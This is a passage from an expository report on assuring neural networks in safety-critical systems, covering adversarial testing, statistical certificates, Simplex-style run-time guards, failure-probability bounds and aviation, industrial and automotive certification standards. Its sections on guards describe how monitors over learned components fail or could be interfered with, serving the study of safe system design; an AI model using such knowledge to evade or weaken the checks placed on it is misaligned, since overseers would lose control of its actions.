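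Adversarial search looks for errors directly. A standard method, projected gradient descent, uses the same kind of calculation as training but changes the input instead of the weights. It repeatedly shifts each pixel a little in the direction that increases the network's error, keeping the total change to any pixel within a set limit. According to the National Academies report, the best networks on one well-known benchmark classified little more than 70% of the images correctly under such attacks.

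The network may still have errors even if the search finds none. Suppose a tester wants to know whether the two-neuron network's output y can exceed 1.5. At (0.5, 0), both neurons are on and y equals 2x₁, so a search starting there increases x₁ and soon finds a violation. At (−0.5, 0), both neurons are off and small changes leave y at zero, so a search starting there has no direction to follow and stops without finding the violation.

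The examples the search does find don't give an error rate either, because it selects inputs that the network gets wrong. An adversarial example disproves a claim of local robustness at that point, but it doesn't show how often the network will fail on ordinary images. Developers need both the search to find weaknesses and a representative sample to measure the error rate.

### Testing one scenario at a time

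The National Academies report combines these kinds of tests in a procedure based on the scenarios that it also uses to set data requirements:

1. The designers collect the scenarios in a catalogue, which includes adversarial attacks that the system has to withstand.
2. A separate team handles verification and validation. It writes its own data requirements and collects its own data, so that a gap in the training data is less likely to recur in the tests.
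3. This team measures the error rate in each scenario. Scenarios in which an error would do more harm get stricter limits.
4. It also checks calibration, which means that the network's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a network is 99% sure of its answer on 10,000 images, about 100 of those answers should be wrong. If 300 are wrong, a braking system that relies on the stated confidence will take too many risks.
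5. The team tests two kinds of detector: one that raises an alarm when an input is unlike anything in the training data, and one that recognises when the system has left its operational domain.
6. Finally, it tests for shortcuts and for resistance to adversarial attacks.

Measuring each scenario separately would expose the detector that misses wheelchair users, if the catalogue included them. It would also multiply the number of test images needed. With 200 scenarios and an error rate limit of 10⁻⁴ in each, the team would need at least six million independent images. If the true error rate were exactly at the limit in every scenario, about ten of the 200 would still pass by chance.

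Novel inputs are the hardest part to test. The team can keep some kinds of object out of the training data and count how many objects of those kinds the detector flags. It can repeat this with different numbers of kinds in the training data, plot the results, and estimate how the detector will do on kinds that nobody has collected yet. This works only if the new kinds resemble the ones the team held back. They may not, the report explains, because a network learns only the features that its training task requires. If no vehicle in the training data had a ladder sticking out at the back, the network may have no feature for it and would then treat a van with a ladder like any other van.

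The report therefore finds that the validity of a learned component rests on assumptions that nobody can check before deployment, particularly about detecting novel inputs and departures from the operational domain. The catalogue has the same weakness, because it is supposed to be exhaustive but the report expects vehicles on public roads to meet things that nobody foresaw. The report proposes to keep collecting new cases after deployment and retraining the system on them, but every retrained version needs testing again.

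### A proposal for statistical certificates

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose turning such measurements into certificates. A public authority would first set the highest acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances, such as glare or a scratched lens, that the network has to tolerate. The developer would then show by sampling, which requires no access to the network's weights, that the failure probability stays within the limit.

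A tool called RoMA tests one image at a time. It takes an image that the network classifies correctly, generates many randomly disturbed versions, and records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer for each one. It checks whether these values follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, and transforms them if they don't. It then uses the curve to calculate how likely a disturbance is to cause an error. A second tool, gRoMA, averages the results over many images and adds a margin for sampling error.

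RoMA can estimate fairly common errors. On small ACAS Xu networks, where an exact calculation is possible, its results were within 1% of the true probabilities and took less than 16 minutes, while the exact calculation took hours. But Levy and Perl's main example is an emergency braking system with a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, and an error of 1% is ten million times larger than that. On a bell curve, a probability of 10⁻⁹ lies six standard deviations from the middle. A few thousand samples contain almost no values that far out, too few to check whether the curve still fits there.

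The margin causes a bigger problem. Levy and Perl calculate it with Hoeffding's inequality, under which an average of n results has at most an e^(−2nt²) chance of being too low by t or more. For 99% confidence, n has to be at least 2.3 / t². They write that developers can work out the sample size in advance, but don't give it for their example. With t = 10⁻⁹, the sample size is 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, which would take about 73,000 years to test at a million images per second. The formula for failure-free tests gives 4.6 billion images, which is already impractical.

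The certificate would also cover less than its name implies. It starts from images the network classifies correctly, so a detector that missed half of all pedestrians could earn a certificate based on the other half. The limit is a rate per hour, while the tools calculate a probability per disturbed image, and the paper doesn't convert one into the other. Levy and Perl acknowledge that random sampling can miss a narrow region of failures and that the certificate is void if conditions change. The braking example contains no measured results.

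The idea is more practical for modest targets. A margin of one percentage point requires about 23,000 images, and an independent laboratory could repeat the test. The authority would have to publish the acceptable failure rate before the test, so that a developer couldn't choose the limit after seeing the results.

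## Guarding a neural network with a simple, provable component

Testing can support a claim that a neural network fails no more than about once in a thousand or ten thousand demands. When a function has to be safer than that, engineers can add a guard, a separate component that checks the network's output at run time and overrides it when it would break a safety rule. The safety claim then depends mostly on the guard, which can be simple enough to prove correct.

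### The network proposes, the guard decides

The standard version of this design is the Simplex architecture, which combines a high-performance controller that nobody has to trust, a simple backup controller, and a monitor that chooses between them. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan et al., 2026) credits the architecture to Lui Sha, one of the paper's co-authors. Engineers first used it to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems (Nesti, Salamini et al., 2025, *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*).

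Suppose a neural network adjusts a furnace's fuel flow to save energy. The furnace trip can guard the network without any changes, since it checks the temperature and shuts off the fuel as the backup. The backup doesn't have to do any of the network's work, because the safe controller only has to maintain or restore safety (*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, 2026). Rushby describes such a monitor as turning a malfunction into a loss of function, so the rest of the plant must be able to cope with a cold furnace.

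*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) distinguishes switching guards, which replace an unsafe command with a backup, from correcting guards, which change the command only as much as safety requires. In the vancomycin example, the patient could safely receive at most 400 mg. If the network proposed 600 mg, a switching guard might give no dose, while a correcting guard would give 400 mg. The correcting guard needs only one line of code, and the safety property holds for any network, so the weights don't need to be verified.

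### What engineers have to show

The safety rule must prevent the harm, and the guard must act early enough. Suppose the furnace tubes fail at 850 °C. At full fuel they heat by at most 5 °C per second, the valve takes two seconds to close, and heat stored in the walls can then add another 15 °C. The guard checks the temperature ten times a second, so it may react up to a tenth of a second late. The tubes can therefore heat by 5 × 2.1 + 15 = 25.5 °C after crossing the guard's temperature limit, so the limit must be no higher than 824.5 °C. The calculation assumes full fuel because the network might command it at the worst moment.

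The guard's code must also implement the rule. Engineers can prove this the same way they proved the trip's contract. The check may reject some safe commands, but it must never accept an unsafe one.

The backup has to work from every state in which the guard may switch to it. Shutting off the fuel cools the furnace from any temperature, but many systems can't just be switched off. Nesti and colleagues used a neural network to balance a pendulum upright on a rotating arm. A simple backup controller can keep the pendulum upright only if it hasn't tipped too far or too fast. Engineers can use control theory to calculate a region of states from which the backup is certain to succeed. The calculated region lies inside the true one, so a guard that uses it may switch too early but not too late. For a small rover with a camera and a laser scanner, the team used fixed limits on speed and on the distance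 to obstacles. Such limits are easier to define but lack the same mathematical guarantee.

Bansal and colleagues prove that a guarded system never takes an action that breaks its rule if the check is sound, a safe action is always available, and the system stays within the conditions engineers designed the guard for. The proof is short because every action either passed the check or came from the backup. But the proof covers only one step at a time, and a command could obey the rule now yet lead to a state where no safe action exists. The rule must therefore also require that the backup will still work in the next state.

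Finally, the network must not be able to interfere with the guard. Neural networks usually run on a large operating system such as Linux, with much third-party code, and their response times vary. Nesti and colleagues ran the network and the guard on the same chip, separated by a hypervisor, a small program that divides the hardware between two operating systems. The guard's side controls the sensors and motors. The hypervisor also reserves memory bandwidth for the guard, which the network could otherwise delay by overloading the memory. If the network's answer arrives late, the backup takes over.

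Handing control back needs a rule too, because rapid switching between two controllers can make a system unstable even if each is stable by itself. The furnace trip's latch prevents such switching.

### Why the probabilities multiply

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, calculate how much safety a guard adds. Their work grew out of the UK's Sizewell B nuclear power station, which has two protection systems. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to claim it has no faults. The secondary system is hard-wired and so simple that it might have none.

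With a neural network as the main channel, the argument goes like this:

1. The system fails on a demand only if the network makes a dangerous error and the guard doesn't stop it.
2. A perfect guard stops every dangerous error, so the guard must be imperfect.
3. Nobody knows which errors an imperfect guard would miss, so the calculation assumes that it misses all of them.
4. Whether the guard is perfect is a fixed fact that doesn't change from one demand to the next. It therefore gives no information about whether the network will fail on this particular demand, and the two probabilities can be multiplied.

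P(system fails) ≤ P(network fails) × P(guard is imperfect)

If the network fails on one demand in 1,000 and the guard has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being imperfect, the bound is 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷ per demand. This is an average over two possibilities. The guard is very probably perfect, in which case the system never fails. If the guard is imperfect, the system may fail as often as the network does.

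The bound also limits the damage if the network gets worse. If conditions change and the network starts to fail on one demand in ten, the bound rises to 10⁻⁵. Even if the network always failed, the bound would be 10⁻⁴.

Engineers can't multiply the failure probabilities of two neural networks in this way, because both are likely to fail on the same hard demands. Step 4 avoids this problem because it uses the probability that the guard is imperfect rather than the guard's failure rate.

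### When the result holds

Each of the two numbers needs its own evidence. The network's 10⁻³ has to come from tests on realistic demands, and someone has to judge every result correctly. The guard's 10⁻⁴ is optimistic. Littlewood and Rushby consider values from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ credible, but hardly any company has built enough similar programs to support 10⁻⁴ with statistics. If the guard's figure is 10⁻² instead, the bound is only 10⁻⁵.

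The assessor may also be wrong about both numbers. *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, by Littlewood and Povyakalo, derives a rule for this case, in which the assessor multiplies the claims and adds the doubts. An assessor who is 95% sure of the network's 10⁻³ and 90% sure of the guard's 10⁻⁴ can be at least 85% sure of 10⁻⁷ for the two together. *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends the analysis to a guard that is only "quasi-perfect", meaning its failure probability is too small to matter in practice.

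A greater difficulty is that one cause can defeat both components. A broken temperature sensor can mislead the network and the guard together. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C for common causes:

P(system fails) ≤ C + P(network fails) × P(guard is imperfect)

UK civil nuclear assessors have a recommended limit of 10⁻⁵ for such claims. With C = 10⁻⁵, the bound in the example becomes 1.01 × 10⁻⁵, about a hundred times worse than the product alone, and a better guard would hardly improve it. Littlewood and Rushby think C can be much smaller for a guard whose rule comes directly from the system's safety analysis, because the guard then shares little with the main channel except sensors and similar equipment. But they cite a 2008 Airbus A330 accident, caused by a poor algorithm for filtering sensor data, as evidence that this shared part can fail.

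### False alarms and badly chosen rules

Every unnecessary intervention is a failure that the system wouldn't have had without the guard. Suppose a guard in a car checks the network's commands ten times a second and wrongly orders an emergency stop once in a million checks. It will raise a false alarm about every 28 hours. If the network gives a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours, there will be about 36 false alarms for each dangerous command.

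If one unnecessary stop in a thousand causes a rear-end collision, the guard causes 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ collisions per hour. The dangerous commands that get past it add at most 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷ per hour. The car is still far safer than without the guard, but almost all the remaining risk comes from false alarms. Making the guard more sensitive would increase the risk from false alarms.

A guard can do harm even if it follows its rule perfectly. In 1997, an American Airlines Airbus A300 went into a series of stalls. One of its monitors treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as impossible, and therefore as a sign of a faulty data connection. The aircraft was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered an automatic reset, and the pilots' instrument displays went blank for a while as the crew tried to recover. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a guard was probably the wrong solution there,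 because the available data couldn't distinguish a violent manoeuvre from a fault.

Attempts to avoid false alarms can also disable a guard. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The fuel computer in charge was giving the right commands, but a fault prevented them from reaching the pumps. A separate monitor could detect low fuel, but the warning system ignored its signal unless both fuel computers had failed, probably to prevent false alarms. Littlewood and Rushby suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed between the tanks. Such a monitor would have raised the alarm much earlier in the flight and seems unlikely to raise false alarms.

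### Storing the network's mistakes

When the correct output is known for every input, engineers can find all of a network's mistakes in advance. Christensen and colleagues did this for their two simplified collision-avoidance systems, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs and descents. They saved the correct advisory for every grid point where a network disagreed with the original table. The network and its saved advisories together form a Safety Net, which first checks for a saved advisory for the current situation and uses the network only if there is none.

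| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Grid points in total | about 2.2 million | about 36.5 million |
| Points where the network is right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the saved mistakes | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

Christensen and colleagues tested the networks on the same points that they used to train them. The test is valid because those points include every one that the system can ever look up. Normally, such a test would be invalid because it couldn't show how a network handles new inputs. A less accurate network would need more storage for its mistakes, but the system's advisories would be the same. On a desktop processor, an answer takes less than 50 microseconds on average, while the real system needs one per second.

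The saving in memory is less convincing. Christensen and colleagues compare their Safety Nets with a table of at least 4 GiB for the full collision-avoidance system, but their simplified systems have far fewer grid points. A plain list with one byte per grid point would give the same advisories in 2.1 MiB for the horizontal system and 34.8 MiB for the vertical one, in each case less than the corresponding Safety Net. They estimate that more compact storage would reduce the vertical Safety Net to about 20 MiB, but a list with two advisories per byte would take only 17.4 MiB. The study therefore shows how to guarantee correct advisories, but any memory saving would have to come from larger tables.

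The guarantee also applies only at the grid points. In flight, the system rounds each measurement to the nearest grid point. The grid for the horizontal system has a point every 9 degrees, so an intruder 10,000 feet away can be almost 800 feet to one side of where the system places it. Near the boundary between two advisories, this error may make the system give the wrong one. The original tables reduce this problem by interpolating between neighbouring points.

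An earlier Safety Net, which Damour and colleagues published in 2021, covers the space between grid points. They divided the inputs into 304,000 boxes and used neural network verifiers to try to prove that the network's advisories agree with the table everywhere in each box. The system uses the table wherever the proof failed. They did this for only one time value and one pair of aircraft speeds.

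Christensen and colleagues also fix both aircraft's speeds at 200 feet per second, while the standard for the real system covers speeds up to about 1,000 feet per second. They estimate that a similarly fine grid for the full horizontal system would have about 1.2 billion points for each network, over 20,000 times as many as theirs. An advisory counts as "correct" here if it agrees with the table, even if the table's advisory would not prevent a collision.

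### Two views of where assurance should come from

Safety Nets need a complete specification, and most tasks for neural networks don't have one. For those tasks, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) distinguish two approaches in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*.

Supporters of the "dependability" perspective want to trust the learned component as little as possible. They argue that tests can't demonstrate very low failure rates, so people have to understand why a critical component works, and nobody understands a large neural network that well. A guard makes this understanding unnecessary because it keeps the system safe, within the limits of its rule, whatever the network does. Developers can also retrain the network without redoing the guard's proof. Engineers have used similar methods for years to include commercial software of unknown quality in critical systems.

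The "trustworthiness" perspective is to build assurance into the learned component itself, through training, testing, analysis and restrictions on what it can do. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer the first approach, but their report also contains good arguments for the second. A simple guard has little information about its surroundings, so it reacts late and abruptly, while a good network could detect the danger earlier and avoid it gently. A guard also protects only against hazards that somebody has turned into a rule. If the hazard is that the system misinterprets its inputs, there may be no simple component that can interpret them more accurately.

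Bloomfield and Rushby mainly criticize the second approach because its supporters often don't work out how much harm a failure could do and therefore how much confidence they need. They see the two approaches as ends of a spectrum and expect real systems to combine them. The multiplication formula supports this view, since making the network ten times more reliable lowers the bound as much as making the guard's imperfection ten times less likely. But a guard can realistically lower the bound by several factors of ten at once if simple sensors can check its rule.

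### When the guard has to see

Many guards can rely on conventional sensors. The furnace trip needs thermometers, and a guard that keeps a drone inside a permitted area needs only an ordinary navigation system. But a guard for a car has to know where the other road users are, and the neural network is the component that finds them.

If the guard gets its list of objects from the network, its calculation omits any pedestrian the network misses. The guard may then approve driving straight ahead, even if its proof is flawless. The network's perception errors therefore belong in C in the formula. If they make up most of the network's failures, the bound is about 10⁻³, and the guard adds almost no protection.

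More sensors don't automatically solve the problem. In 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Its radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and classified her as a vehicle. The lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances, then classified her as "other", a vehicle, a bicycle and "unknown" at different moments. Because the label kept changing, the software never correctly predicted her path.

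A guard can be simpler than the neural network it checks because it can brake for an obstacle without identifying it. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a guard that detects obstacles using lidar and a conventional algorithm. The guard is certain to detect an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle's height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm.

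This formula can be used to calculate a safe speed. If k is 0.01 and b is 0.1 metres, for example, the guard detects a stationary obstacle half a metre high from 40 metres away. A car travelling at 83 km/h can stop within that distance if it reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s². For an obstacle 20 cm high, the detection distance drops to 10 metres and the safe speed to about 38 km/h.

This guard can only order a full stop, so it may brake hard when a small correction would do. In *Synergistic Simplex*, the guard first reports which limit the driving software's plan would break and lets the software propose another. The guard may also use the network's lane detection, and the paper derives conditions under which this doesn't weaken the original guarantee. That guarantee covers only undetected obstacles. It doesn't help if the network misreads a red traffic light, because lidar can't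 detect the light's colour.

Collisions with something straight ahead are also only one kind of accident. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study of human drivers that sorted accidents into 37 categories. They cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which automatic emergency brakes were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but not at all effective against side collisions at junctions.

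A second perception system, with its own sensors and training data, may detect what the first one misses, but that doesn't justify multiplying their error rates. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) give the second system the more modest task of reducing how often the emergency brake has to act. Suppose the main system mistakes an obstacle for a cardboard box and plans to drive over it. The second system detects an object it can't identify and changes lanes early enough that the emergency brake doesn't have to act. If it prevents nine out of ten emergency stops, it also prevents nine out of ten of the rear-end collisions that those stops might cause. The safety claim still depends on the emergency brake, and a mistake by the second system reduces comfort more often than safety.

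A guard is much easier to build for a limited situation, such as "forward collisions on highways at less than 80 mph". Bloomfield and Rushby propose a set of guards for different situations and a selector that activates the right one. But the selector will probably need machine learning to recognise the situation. They expect this to be a fairly simple task, for which evidence about the learned component may be good enough. That is plausible for telling a highway from a city street, but less so for judging whether fog is too thick.

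Developers can also change the system's job. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, an autonomous shuttle bus gets its own isolated track instead of sharing the road with cars and pedestrians. The bus's guard then no longer needs sophisticated perception, but someone must build the track and keep people off it.

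## What certification standards accept

Engineers can certify a guard written in ordinary code like any other airborne software, but the neural network behind it meets only some of the objectives in DO-178C. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards in the United States and Europe, has worked on this problem since 2019. It began with a gap analysis, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, of how and why existing standards can't be used reliably for AI. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for an FAA meeting, the main gaps are that people can't directly understand a trained model's design and that the details training produces don't trace back to the functions the aircraft needs.

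### Objective by objective

An assessor can split a submission into the weights and the code that runs the network. The code can meet every objective in the table, as the helicopter weight estimator suggests, so the table covers only the weights. Its last column combines regulators' guidance with the National Academies' recommendations.

| Objective | Can the weights meet it? | What engineers provide instead |
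|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Partly: limits on physical quantities, but no formula for "pedestrian" | Data requirements, an operational domain and a performance target |
| Traceability | Only for the network as a whole | Records linking each requirement to data, a training run and the tested model |
| Code review | No | Review of the data, the labels and the training process |
| Structural coverage | Only trivially | Data and tests that represent the whole operational domain |
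| No unintended function | No | Evidence of stable behaviour, searches for shortcuts, monitoring in service |
| Robustness | Partly: proofs for small networks or small regions | Tests with abnormal and borderline inputs, and proofs where possible |

Slides from SAE International and EUROCAE equate safety in machine learning with performance at thresholds and accepted errors. They also class a deployed model as either "correct and qualified" or "incorrect and not qualified", which resembles the rule for ordinary software, but here a correct model can still make errors. If the requirement is to detect 95% of approaching aircraft, a network that misses one in twenty is correct. The assessor has to find out where the 95% came from and whether the rest of the system can tolerate the misses.

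Traceability records are useful for neural networks but prove less than they do for code. If a requirement calls for training images of wheelchair users, an assessor can check that the images exist, are labelled correctly and were used in training. These checks do not show that the network learned to recognise wheelchair users.

The term "robustness" can also mislead, because in DO-178 it means tolerance of abnormal inputs, while in neural network research it usually means tolerance of small changes to normal ones. A proof of local robustness applies to a dirty lens or a failed sensor only if the proved region includes the inputs they produce.

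The substitutes reduce but don't remove the doubt about unintended function. A search for shortcuts can reveal that a network recognizes bears by the snow behind them, but it can't show that the network uses no other shortcut.

### Aviation

The joint committee's standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324, is still a draft. SAE's first ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee hoped at the time to publish in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's web page, gave a target date of 31 December. Supporting documents, including worked examples, are due in mid-2027.

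The August 2025 draft covers only networks that learn from examples with known answers (supervised learning) and stop learning before they enter service. It applies up to Level C, the software level for failures classed as major, so engineers can't use it if the safety analysis calls for Level A or B.

This ceiling applies to the component, which can have a lower level than the function it serves. ARP4754A, the aviation guideline for whole systems, allows two independent components to share a function whose failure would be catastrophic, as long as engineers develop one to Level A and the other to at least Level C. A network with a Level A guard could in principle fit this rule. The assessor would have to check that the two are independent, and a guard that gets its list of obstacles from the network is not independent of it.

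EASA has gone further towards binding rules, but hasn't adopted any yet. In November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that comments had closed in March and EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will apply these general specifications to particular parts of aviation.

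In Halldale's trade article *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says its proposal initially limits how critical an AI system may be and rules out learning during operation. *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article on the drone regulation site 120magl, says the proposal excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic. If that is right, EASA's rules could cover a network whose failure would be hazardous, one grade below catastrophic, while the draft standard that industry is writing to show compliance does not cover it.

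Levy and Perl complain that the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be safe without stating an acceptable failure probability. Aviation already has such figures, and 120magl reports that the proposal uses them, down to one failure in a billion hours. But aviation has no accepted way to show that a neural network meets the strictest of them.

EASA's more detailed guidance is in its AI Concept Paper, which is advisory. Issue 2, from March 2024, covers Level 1 and Level 2 AI. Level 1 systems assist a person, and Level 2 systems act under a person's oversight. These levels describe how work is divided between the system and people, and are separate from software levels A to E. In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 3 that adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 AI, which is advanced automation with little or no human involvement. Comments closed on 12 August.

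Christensen and colleagues describe the paper's "W-shaped" development process. It takes the usual V, which runs down from requirements to code and back up through testing, and adds phases for training the model and verifying it. In place of coverage and traceability inside the model, developers have to provide:

- a quantified limit on how much worse the network may perform on new data than on the data used to develop it;
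- verification against the requirements;
- evidence that the network is stable and robust throughout its operational domain, including unusual cases.

Christensen and colleagues add that statistical testing alone can't meet these objectives, because no finite set of tests covers a large input space. They avoid this problem in their Safety Nets by checking every grid point against the original table. They summarise an earlier study's argument that such a check amounts to exhaustive verification against the requirements, since the table is the specification. This is the strongest approach to the requirements objective that anyone has proposed for a network, but it requires an existing table. Christensen and colleagues are inconsistent about whether EASA demands that much. Their abstract says the guidelines require fully correct outputs, while their introduction says Safety Nets exceed EASA's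 requirements.

EASA (2026), in a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, suggests questions to put to an applicant, several of which address the weak points of a learned component. Authorities could ask what the system should not be used for, whether the validation evidence covers abnormal and borderline conditions, and how that evidence connects to the safety assessment. They could also ask how the developers selected and labeled the data, and how anyone will notice after deployment that the data have drifted or that performance has fallen.

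Under a rule in the same paper, an AI-based tool may need no qualification if something else fully and independently verifies its output. This exemption would seem to cover a language model that writes proofs when a trusted proof checker examines every step. A neural network verifier that returns only "proved" provides no proof to check, so it would need qualification if it counted as an AI-based tool. The existing rules on tool qualification lead to much the same result for ordinary verification tools.

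The US FAA published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024. It sets out a plan but gives applicants no method of compliance. It distinguishes AI that has finished learning from AI that keeps learning in use, and proposes starting with low-risk applications. Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* describes the FAA as working from concrete cases and learning from each project.

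People in the industry disagree about how much understanding of a system a regulator should require. Ford, one of the speakers in that article, would verify a function by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whatever technology it uses. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that systems whose decision-making nobody can understand or track are unsuitable for safety functions. Ford's position is workable at Level C, where tests can provide some evidence about whether software meets the tolerable failure rate, but Level A requires another basis for confidence because tests can't provide that evidence there.

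### ForMuLA and the use of proofs as evidence

EASA and the avionics maker Collins Aerospace examined one such reason in a 2023 joint study called ForMuLA (Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance). Their example was a convolutional neural network that estimates the remaining useful life of a mechanical bearing. Its inputs are information about the flight and measurements of the bearing's condition over a series of time steps. Maintenance staff could use the estimate to decide when to replace the bearing, so an overestimate could delay a necessary repair.

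The properties suited to a component that estimates a bearing's remaining life include stability and monotonicity. Stability means that small changes in the measurements change the estimate by only a limited amount, and monotonicity means that signs of faster wear never increase the estimated life. Both are formulas over inputs and outputs, so a verifier can check them without knowing the bearing's true remaining life. The tools checked them only in regions around chosen inputs, so a proof for one region didn't extend to the rest of the operational domain.

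The study proposed that such proofs should earn credit towards EASA's objectives for the stability and robustness of a trained model. This credit is narrower than what DO-333 gives for ordinary code, where a proof can replace tests of the requirements. A stable and robust model can still give inaccurate estimates, so developers would still have to measure accuracy on test data.

Collins also contributed networks of this kind to VNN-COMP, where researchers could try their verifiers on an industrial problem. Another EASA research project, MLEAP, dealt with questions that these proofs leave open, including whether data are complete and representative and whether a network generalises. Outside aviation, a draft ISO/IEC specification on verifying AI systems, DTS 42119-3, includes theorem proving, model checking and symbolic analysis. Guidance for learned components therefore includes proof, mostly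 as a supplement to testing.

### Industrial plant and road vehicles

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 barely covers learned components. The standard defines four safety integrity levels, from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the strictest. Its table of software design techniques lists AI for fault correction, which the standard neither recommends nor advises against at SIL 1, but advises against at SIL 2 and above. The entry doesn't cover a network that performs the safety function itself.

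For a furnace trip that acts on demand, SIL 2 means a failure probability between 10⁻³ and 10⁻² per demand. About 3,000 representative demands without a failure would support the stricter end of that range, and some networks could achieve this. But the standard also calls for measures against design faults at every SIL, and a good test result doesn't normally replace them.

ISO and IEC published a technical report on the subject, ISO/IEC TR 5469, in 2024. It is advisory and contains no requirements, so nobody can certify a product against it. It sorts AI technology into three classes:

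- Class I: existing functional safety standards are sufficient.
- Class II: they aren't sufficient, but engineers can identify the properties the component needs and methods for achieving them.
- Class III: engineers can't identify such properties and methods.

The developers of a Class II component list the properties it needs and show how they achieved each one, from data collection through training to operation. This takes the place of coverage and traceability. TR 5469 also considers how the AI is used. A network that adjusts the furnace's fuel isn't part of the trip, but it can affect how often the trip has to act, so it still matters to the safety analysis. TR 5469 sets no ceiling like aviation's Level C. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to contain actual requirements. It was still a draft in 2025, so an assessor should check its status before accepting a claim of compliance.

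For road vehicles, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which has less standing than a full international standard. It supplements ISO 26262, which deals with faults, and ISO 21448, which deals with hazards that arise when a system works as designed but not well enough, such as when a pedestrian detector misses somebody in fog. PAS 8800 calls for safety requirements for the AI component, controlled data sets, monitoring after release and a reasoned argument that the evidence is sufficient. It likewise sets no general upper limit on the safety level.

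UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, also relies on an argument called a safety case. The National Academies explain that every claim in a safety case needs evidence and a chain of reasoning. Developers can therefore choose evidence that suits a neural network, but the assessor must decide how much is enough. A report on the website of the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation notes that tests may miss unusual cases in poorly behaved models, and that monitors are effective only if they limit the AI system.

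### Approvals so far

As of early December 2026, no civil aviation authority is known to have approved a learned component for an airborne function whose failure could be catastrophic. AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots, reported in late 2025 that no authority had certified any safety-critical AI technology for civil aviation.

The best-documented candidate is PilotEye, which uses cameras to detect other aircraft. Its developer, Daedalean, is seeking FAA and EASA approval at Level C, according to AIN (2025). Daedalean's chief executive told AOPA that nobody had tried the regulators' new concepts in practice before this project. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expected EASA to approve systems that warn of a runway overrun first, followed by traffic detection systems. Both kinds of system warn pilots, who can still look outside themselves.

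Authorities have approved AI for aviation security. SeeTrue (2026) announced that the European Civil Aviation Conference had certified its software for finding prohibited items in baggage scans. The certification was based on the software's performance in the conference's official tests. In one approved use, an operator sees the image only when the software raises an alarm, so no operator would look at the scan of a bag in which it missed a weapon. This places considerable trust in a component that nobody has proved correct, but airport security has other layers, and its approval process doesn't require a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

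Waymo's driverless taxis already use neural networks to detect pedestrians and other vehicles, a task in which an error can kill. US carmakers self-certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no federal agency approves the networks before they go into use. California requires a permit for a driverless service, and the company must state where and in what conditions its vehicles can drive and describe how it tested them there. The permit covers the vehicles and their operation, so it doesn't establish a failure rate for the network that another developer could cite.

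## Whether proof can reach large general-purpose models

California's permit for a driverless taxi service lists the places and driving conditions in which the service may operate. Nobody can write such a list for a large language model, because the same model may translate a letter, answer a medical question and operate a web browser, and its developer releases it before knowing most of its uses.

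### The procedure applied to a language model

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, divide the engineering of a critical system into eight steps:

1. Describe the environment in which the system will work.
2. State what the system must do there.
3. Look for hazards.
4. Write safety requirements.
5. Check that these requirements deal with every hazard.
6. Specify how the system will work.
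7. Build the system and verify it.
8. Argue in a safety case that all this work justifies the safety claim.

It is hard to specify and verify how a system containing a neural network works, because nobody understands the network in enough detail. With a foundation model, a large model meant for many applications, the first five steps are also hard, because the model's environment is unknown until somebody builds an application around it.

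A safety requirement for the text itself, such as "never explain how to make a poisonous gas", is hard to write as a formula over words. A label that warns against mixing bleach with ammonia contains the same fact as instructions for doing it. A formula would either block the label or miss instructions that use other names for the two liquids. Harm can also build up over several replies that each look innocent.

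Some requirements on text are exact, for example that no reply contains a certain credit card number. A proof that a model meets such a requirement would have to cover every possible input. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, reads up to 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 50,257, so the number of its full-length inputs has 4,815 digits. Engineers can much more easily write a guard, a few lines of ordinary code that search each reply for the number, and prove that code correct. But the model could still spell the digits out as words, which the requirement does not cover.

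### What researchers have proved about transformers

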